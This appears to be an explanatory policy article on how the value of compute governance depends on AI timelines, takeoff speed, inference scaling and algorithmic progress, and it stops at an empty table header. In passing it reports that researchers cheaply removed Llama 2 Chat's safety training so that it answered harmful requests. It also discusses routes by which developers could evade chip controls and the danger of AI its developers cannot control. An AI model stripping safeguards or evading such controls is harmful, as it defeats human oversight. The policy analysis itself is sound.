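# How the value of compute governance depends on AI timelines and takeoff speed

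## Compute rules, AI timelines and takeoff speed

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, AI chips and data centres to monitor, steer or limit AI development. "Compute" means processing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and several countries subsidise chip factories or buy computing time for researchers outside the big technology companies. What such measures can achieve depends on when AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities, how fast they improve once they are close to that point, and whether that improvement still requires more chips.

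### How people count compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large AI model takes so many of them that the counts come in powers of ten, such as 10^26. FLOP measures work done. For capacity, analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would give the same performance. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so running time links the two measures:

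total FLOP = H100-equivalents × 10^15 per second × seconds of running time

A hypothetical training run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents would take roughly 116 days, since the cluster performs 10^19 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^23 a day. Four times as many chips would finish in 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. A rule that limits FLOP applies to one training run, while a rule that limits H100-equivalents applies to whoever holds the chips.

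Developers use compute for three purposes. Training compute creates a model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, usually in many smaller runs before and between the large ones. Inference compute runs the finished model for users, often as many copies at once. Much of the same hardware can serve all three purposes, and its owner can switch it between them by changing the software. An inspector who counts the chips in a building therefore can't tell from the count alone whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

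### Why chips are easier to govern than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, is the standard account. It compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so someone can obtain a complete copy while the owner keeps the original. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that follow from this or from how the industry makes them.

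Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which draws a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to ship them and a cloud company can close an account. They are also quantifiable because an official can count them and multiply by the known performance of each. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. A government that can influence one of these companies can influence much of the world's supply.

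Sastry and colleagues then ask what policymakers could do with this leverage, and answer with three functions.

Visibility means knowing who is developing what. A government might require cloud providers and AI developers to report large training runs, or join an international registry that records where AI chips are. It might also monitor workloads to identify the kind of computation without exposing the customer's data. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. Examples include subsidised compute for safety research, a joint international AI project and attempts to change the overall pace of progress. Enforcement means stopping what the rules forbid. For instance, limits on chip-to-chip networking would prevent a buyer from joining many permitted chips into one forbidden cluster. Under multiparty control, a risky training run could not start until several parties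 had consented.

When the paper appeared, governments and companies were piloting some of these ideas, while others still needed fundamental research. The co-authors disagree about which ideas are desirable, and they warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power. They also concede that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive kind of AI, biases the analysis towards finding compute important. The limits on effectiveness they list include better algorithms and hardware, and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. A rule that is sound in principle can therefore arrive too late or stop being useful.

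### Two separate quantities

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 review of recent forecasts by the blogger thezvi, separates the time until a system with particular abilities exists from the time until it affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, and until a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A forecaster could consistently give quite different dates for these four.

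An AI timeline is the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability, and takeoff speed is how quickly it then reaches a much higher one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, treats the speed of capability gain as a separate dispute from whether current methods can reach human-level AI.

Suppose A is an AI that can do all the work of an AI company's research staff, and B is an AI that beats top human experts at every kind of desk work. In a hypothetical world with a late arrival and a fast takeoff, A arrives in 2045, when chips are plentiful. Millions of copies of A can start research at once, and B follows four months later. Regulators who start in 2026 have nineteen years to prepare but almost no time to react once A appears. In another world, with an early arrival and a slow takeoff, A arrives in 2028,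 but each further improvement depends on huge experiments that have to wait for new power stations and chip factories, so B doesn't arrive until 2040. The same regulators have barely two years to prepare, but another twelve to watch, learn and tighten the rules.

Researchers measure takeoff speed in several ways. The most direct measure is the time between milestones, as in the two worlds just described, which depends heavily on where the forecaster places those milestones. Another is a multiplier on the pace of progress. At a multiplier of two, one calendar year brings as much improvement as two years did before. This multiplier can be much smaller than the gain in individual workers' productivity. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in informal polls and interviews that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company's measured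 progress ran at about twice its earlier rate. The two figures can differ partly because programmers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Forecasters also track the doubling time of some capability. Most often this is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, takeoff is under way. Takeoff can also be measured by economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. These measures can diverge widely, since a model may improve quickly in the laboratory while firms take years to reorganise around it.

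### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group now thought that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier.

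In November they moved much further, prompted by *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an eleven-week investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

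Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

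This forecast depends heavily on one investigation of one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the evidence supports the conclusion. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest source and admit that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors. Their methods also give different dates. Their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating staff members' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. thezvi accepts that the evidence points to earlier dates, but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

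The writer Ramez Naam disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research work. In that work, models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

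A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months it would delay a forecast by only about twenty months. Naam's stronger point is that task length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will never close. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and it excludes Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

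Most other forecasts are later, and they concern different milestones. Tom's Guide's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis predicts AGI by 2028* reports an interview in which the head of Google's AI laboratory predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most tasks, by 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had already moved from about fifty years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. The dates in the table below come from the site's question list of 26 July 2026.

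The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI and its median arrival year, 2050. That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, according to the institute's June 2026 summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round.

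| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's whole research staff (SAR) | 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
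| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |

Part of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. Researchers in a single survey put the automation of every occupation 56 years later than the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply. The two descriptions sound similar, and the organisers could not fully explain the difference. The surveys' age also explains some of the spread. Neither could take account of METR's assessment, and the AI Impacts answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published. The AI Impacts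 sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the organisers drew their list from.

The panels' recent record is another reason for caution about their late dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he marks his own numbers as too slow as well. Errors over eighteen months are weak evidence about the accuracy of a date in 2050, but they do suggest that these groups react late when progress speeds up.

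Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies they think unlikely.

### Three claims about compute rules

Arguments about timing and compute governance come down to three claims, each of which names a different way for the rules to fail.

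One concern is that short timelines leave too little time to build monitoring. Every measure has a lead time between the decision to adopt it and the point when it covers enough compute to matter. A chip registry needs a legal basis, staff, and reports from sellers and owners, and somebody has to trace the chips already sold. If SAR arrives in 2027, a registry that a government approves at the end of 2026 and completes three years later will come too late. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about institutional preparation in general. They argue that it is urgent because events may overtake it if the forecasts of one to four years are right.

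The opposite worry is that if progress is slow, efficiency gains will have time to make the controls ineffective. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and cheaper hardware increases what a fixed budget can buy. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, that the requirement halves each year, and that a group can gather 1,000 without coming under the rules. The requirement would fall to 1,000 in a little under seven years. If the rules took two years to put in place, they would be effective for less than five. On these numbers, a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to build until 2045 would appear long after the rules had stopped working.

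Together, these two claims imply that compute rules are useful in a middle range of timelines, when the danger comes after governments have built the controls but while the controls are still effective. The width of that range depends on actual rates of progress and lead times.

The remaining claim is that software progress inside existing clusters bypasses rules on chips, because a developer that already owns many chips can keep finding better methods without buying more. If true, this would undermine the rules on any timeline. In the extreme case, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. The claim has some support from METR, which is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

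That finding, however, concerns the change in pace and covers only training compute. Anthropic's researchers still needed chips to run their experiments and the AI models that assisted them. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. If they are right, a cap on chips would still slow such a company. If AI-driven research needs little additional compute, the cap would do little to slow a developer whose data centres are already full.

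## How much compute dangerous AI capabilities need

Limits on chips hold back only projects that need more chips than they can get unnoticed. The case for compute rules therefore depends on how far required compute exceeds unmonitored compute. Required compute is the amount needed at a given date to train a model with a particular dangerous capability. Unmonitored compute is the amount an actor can gather without coming under the rules. While required compute is much larger, anyone who wants to build the model has to use chips that a regulator knows about.

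### The leverage argument

The most recent full version of the argument comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development, and he describes an international agreement for doing so. States would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory onwards. For such a scheme to work, four things have to be true:

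1. Training a model with the dangerous capability takes at least some minimum amount of compute.
2. Nobody can gather that amount outside the monitored data centres.
3. Nobody can get the capability more cheaply, for example by copying or adapting a model that already exists.
4. Regulators can recognise a forbidden training run and stop it.

Barnett reduces most of this to two conditions. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Rules much milder than a ban depend on the same logic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments let companies accumulate very large amounts of compute only if they submit to oversight. This works only if a company can't reach the same capability with less compute.

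A wider gap lets a rule withstand more reductions in required compute. The hundredfold gap in the earlier example closed after fewer than seven halvings, whereas a thousandfold gap would last for almost ten. Leverage in this sense grows with the logarithm of the gap and disappears once the gap closes.

The compute that hidden chips can supply depends on how long they run. One thousand H100-equivalents working at 30% of peak speed, the rate that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, would perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A hidden cluster of this size could therefore in principle repeat GPT-4's training, although the resulting model would be years behind the frontier by the time it was finished. Anyone setting a limit on cluster size has to consider how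 long a group might be willing to wait.

### Training, adapting and running a model

Estimates of how much compute a capability needs may refer to training a model from scratch, adapting an existing one, running a single copy, or running many copies. The amounts differ enormously.

Training a model from scratch takes the most compute. For a frontier model, Barnett gives a figure of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors most AI developers use. If these are H100s running at 30% of peak speed, they perform 2.6 × 10^25 or 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

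Adapting a trained model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, usually takes around 1% of the original training compute, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run can raise capabilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With one GPU and $200, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were public. This made the model willing to answer harmful requests but didn't give it new knowledge. If a model with public weights already had dangerous capabilities, removing its safety training would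 be enough to make them usable.

Distillation is another cheap route: a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that let a developer reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. The first three start from somebody else's training run, so the leverage argument holds only while nobody can obtain a suitable model.

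Running one copy takes very little compute, and some arithmetic shows why. For the usual design of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token, or word fragment, in the training data. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a hypothetical model has a trillion parameters and its developer trains it on ten trillion tokens:

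training: 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^12 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Generating the answer takes one thirty-billionth of the training compute, or two seconds of a single H100's peak output. In practice, the minimum number of chips depends on memory, because the whole model has to fit in the chips' combined memory. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models total around one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen chips could hold them. Sastry and colleagues similarly estimate that perhaps a few dozen chips are needed. Training the hypothetical model on the same thirteen chips would take nearly 500 years.

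Running a model at scale raises the compute requirement again. Sastry and colleagues note that a popular model needs thousands of chips in specialised data centres to serve its users. A developer with enough chips to train a frontier model can also run a huge number of copies of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

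This difference is why advocates of compute rules want to act before training. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use alone would fail against the worst risks, because a thief can run a stolen model on few chips and the harm from a single output, such as a pathogen design, can spread far beyond the computer that produced it. Barnett adds that deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reassure rival states, because a terabyte of data is easy to copy and no government could prove to another that it had kept no copies.

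### What each capability has needed so far

The training compute of the first model to show a capability is a poor measure of the minimum that capability requires. Its developer was usually trying to build the best general model, and a project with a narrower aim might have needed less. Public figures are also scarce because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, the leading companies increasingly withhold them. The table converts some of the available figures into chips, again assuming the chips run at 30% of peak speed.

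| Model or legal threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, first version | 10^20 | Less than one (a single chip would take about four days) |
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10^23 | Under 40 |
| US reporting threshold of 2023, biological models | 10^23 | About 40 |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10^25 | About 3,900 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | About 7,700 |
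| US reporting threshold of 2023, general models | 10^26 | About 39,000 |

**Biological and chemical weapons.** A general language model might help by explaining and planning, while a narrow model works directly on biological data. There is no agreed amount of compute at which a general model's help becomes dangerous. Heim and Koessler write that the risks are highly uncertain at every level of training compute, and they regard any threshold as a compromise between catching too many models and too few.

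Narrow biological models are hard to govern with compute rules. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a valuable scientific tool, and it is in the table only to show how little compute such models can require. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that similar tools could contribute to weapons development. In its 2023 executive order, the US government tried to allow for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one, but President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had survived, many universities and small companies could obtain 40 chips, so the compute required is hardly more than anyone can gather unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues accept that rules on chips would either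 miss such models or burden harmless research, and that governments will need other policies for them.

**Cyber attack.** There is also no agreed figure for cyber attack. Pilz and colleagues expect that abilities such as exploiting software vulnerabilities will need high general performance and so appear first at the companies that spend most on compute. However, training compute may understate the danger. Ord points out that a model gains most from extra running time on tasks where it can check its own answers, such as programming. A model can test whether an exploit works, so hacking is probably another such task. One copy of the model might be enough to attack a single target, but attacking thousands of organisations at once takes a large cluster.

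**Automating AI research.** Frontier models seem to do part of this work already, since METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to its use of AI. If Barnett's range applies to those models, they took tens of thousands of GPUs to train, but nobody knows how much compute a complete replacement for a research staff would need. The compute needed to run a model matters more here than for weapons. A company with a training cluster can run enough copies to match a very large research department and still have chips left for experiments, while a group running one stolen copy gains only an assistant. Barnett still counts models that can do AI research as catastrophically dangerous, because they could find more efficient algorithms without another large training run.

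*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes **broadly superhuman AI** as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. It gives no estimate of how much compute such AI needs, and lists trends in the compute requirements of frontier systems among its open research questions. It notes that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

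Older estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI started from the brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One H100 runs at about that speed. The same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used such estimates to forecast when companies could afford to train an AI that transforms the economy. One of her reference points was the computation a brain does from birth to adulthood, which is about 10^24 FLOP (a billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP a second). Another was all the computation done by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, around 10^41 FLOP.

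A range of seventeen powers of ten is too wide to help set a threshold. The lifetime figure was too low for the methods of 2023, since GPT-4's training used about twenty times as much compute and the model still couldn't do most human intellectual work. Cotra had treated the lifetime figure as one end of a broad distribution, and in 2022 she moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. Carlsmith's estimate has held up better as a warning about the compute needed to run AI. If he is right, a human-level AI could eventually run on a single chip.

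### Cheaper access and higher performance

All these figures fall over time as methods improve and chips get cheaper. Whether that defeats compute rules depends on what makes a capability dangerous. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns those operations into performance p:

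p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve each year, so a given level of performance costs less over time (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance (the performance effect). A company that spends heavily therefore discovers a new capability first. A mid-sized firm can reproduce it later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the heavy spender has moved on to something stronger.

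If a capability is dangerous even when others have better models, the access effect decides the outcome. Pilz and colleagues suggest biotechnology as a possible example, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. An AI that its developers can't control is also dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. Compute rules can delay the spread of such capabilities but can't prevent it, so their value depends on what governments do with the delay.

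The performance effect helps when a capability is dangerous only if attackers are ahead of defenders. A company with the strongest model can look for software vulnerabilities and fix them before attackers with last year's capabilities find them. Overseeing the few largest developers could then be enough for a long time, even while older capabilities spread to everyone. But defenders don't benefit automatically, because somebody has to offer the stronger model to hospitals and water companies, and they have to install the repairs.

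The advantage can also disappear. Pilz and colleagues use the term "performance ceiling" for a point beyond which extra performance brings no practical benefit. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then using more compute has brought almost no further benefit. If some kind of attack has a similar ceiling, weaker actors will catch up with the leaders, who will keep only the ability to run more copies. A leader can also lose its advantage by publishing a model's weights or having them stolen.

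### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticizes the use of training compute in regulation. She asks whether bigger is always better in computer science and whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and expects fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria, and a clearer definition of how to count FLOP.

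Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the training task), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, some abilities have appeared suddenly while loss fell smoothly, and risk also depends on who the attackers are and how well society can cope. They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

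Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute is a crude proxy for risk but good enough for a first filter. A company can calculate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the company's code, and a developer using given methods can't reduce it without making the model worse. Supporters would use compute to decide which models need notification and testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and warns against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models competently, and that asking developers to register large models does little harm even when the proxy is wrong.

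Compute thresholds need updating. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators may want to raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Measurement is also a weakness. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

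Only some of Hooker's criticism matters for the leverage argument, which requires that small training runs can't produce dangerous models. Narrow biological models are already a plausible exception. The argument doesn't require every large training run to be dangerous, because a huge but harmless model only creates some paperwork for its developer and takes up some of the regulator's time. Compute can therefore be a useful place to intervene even if it predicts risk poorly among large models.

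### Capability bought at running time

A different objection is that developers have found a way to improve models without training them on more compute. In inference scaling, a model spends far more compute on each task, for instance by reasoning at length or producing many answers and selecting the best. Ord proposes a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, measured in powers of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

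A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its normal inference compute would have effective training compute of 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27. It would fall below both the EU and US thresholds despite performing like models well above them. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold regime imposes any obligation on inference.

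Ord cautions that the gains his formula describes vary by task, and that many techniques plateau, after which extra compute is wasted. But he also points to OpenAI's o3, which made productive use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. He wrote in early 2025, when anonymous employees were reporting disappointing results from larger training runs, and his strongest conclusions assume that training runs would stop growing.

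Inference scaling weakens thresholds on training much more than it weakens control over chips. If the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example used 10,000 times as much compute per answer, each answer would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 18 hours on one H100 at 30% of peak speed. A group with a single important question could easily get that much compute. Answering a million such questions a day would take around 770,000 chips. Barnett similarly argues that if dangerous results need enough inference compute, they may be possible only on clusters that regulators already monitor.

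For the same reason, Ord expects inference scaling to make the arrival of human-level AI less abrupt. If a new model needs 100 times as much compute per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies at first. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them. Stolen or openly published weights would also be worth less, since whoever obtained them would still have to pay for the inference.

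These benefits shrink if companies use the extra inference compute during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to produce similar answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by learning to predict the moves it had found through long searches. The resulting model again needs little compute to run, and the compute that produced it may not appear in the official count. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute in comparison. Months later, OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1 with a chart showing that performance rose as the company used more compute for training after the main run. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering this, since its recitals count the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training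 data towards the threshold.

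## How algorithmic and hardware progress weaken compute controls over time

Better algorithms and cheaper chips both narrow the gap between required and unmonitored compute. These gains compound each year, so the date when the gap closes depends mostly on how fast algorithms and chips improve. Researchers broadly agree on the recent hardware trend, but their estimates of the yearly factor by which algorithmic progress reduces required compute range from about 2x to 60x.

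### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress, which is one of the lowest, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each model predicted the words in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. It fitted these results to a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The equation was adjusted so that each parameter and each word of training text counted for more as the years passed, at the rate that best fitted the data. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to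 gains of between 1.8x and 6.3x a year.

This figure covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later steps such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to reason at length, which now account for much of the improvement in leading models. The team also cautions that, although their rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed between 2014 and 2023, they never observed a reduction that large and don't claim that a tiny modern model could match a huge older one.

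Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, C. They assumed that C depends on training compute, F, and on a number b that stands for the quality of the developer's methods:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k sets how much capability rises as compute grows. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed C therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

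That estimate depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models in three families. Using one family alone gives 4x a year, using another gives 20x, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central figure to 9x.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Scher divided an index that averages ten benchmarks into levels five points apart. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median reduction across the levels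 was 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x. After considering other evidence, he estimates 20x overall, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Followers can progress faster than the frontier because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year.

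Scher's method is sensitive to outliers, though. The rates at individual capability levels ran from about 2x to 30,000x. At one level, the trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week, so xAI probably used more compute than it needed. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another heavily trained model, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Developers have also had more time to tune recent models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer. A commenter who raised several of these objections still thought 3x was too low for catch-up, and expected the compute required for one capability level to fall almost 13-fold within a year.

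### Whether small actors get the same gains

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single rate for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give evidence that developers with more compute gain more from it. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade, and found that together the inventions cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Even with published estimates for inventions they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100x, far short of the estimated 22,000x.

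The transformer, the design behind today's language models, explains much of the difference. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target in these experiments and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend holds up to the compute budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage is several hundredfold. Including this extrapolation, the total compute saving that can be accounted for between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. Two changes provide 88% of it (measured in logarithms): the transformer itself and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

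This finding helps compute rules less than it might seem to, because only groups with very little compute would miss most of the gains. The 3,360x figure applies to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and sixteen H100s working for a year can do about fifteen times as much. A modest hidden cluster is therefore big enough to benefit from the inventions of the last decade, and would miss only future inventions that work solely at much larger scales. The extrapolation is long, though, because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP. They also didn't cover reasoning or other training after the main run.

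Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates, gives as examples carefully filtered text, text written by other models, and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and used about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A small group can make such gains if it has access to a suitable teacher.

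The review's author, who worked on some of the earlier studies, guesses that the overall rate is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He stresses that this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Source | What the rate describes | Central estimate per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
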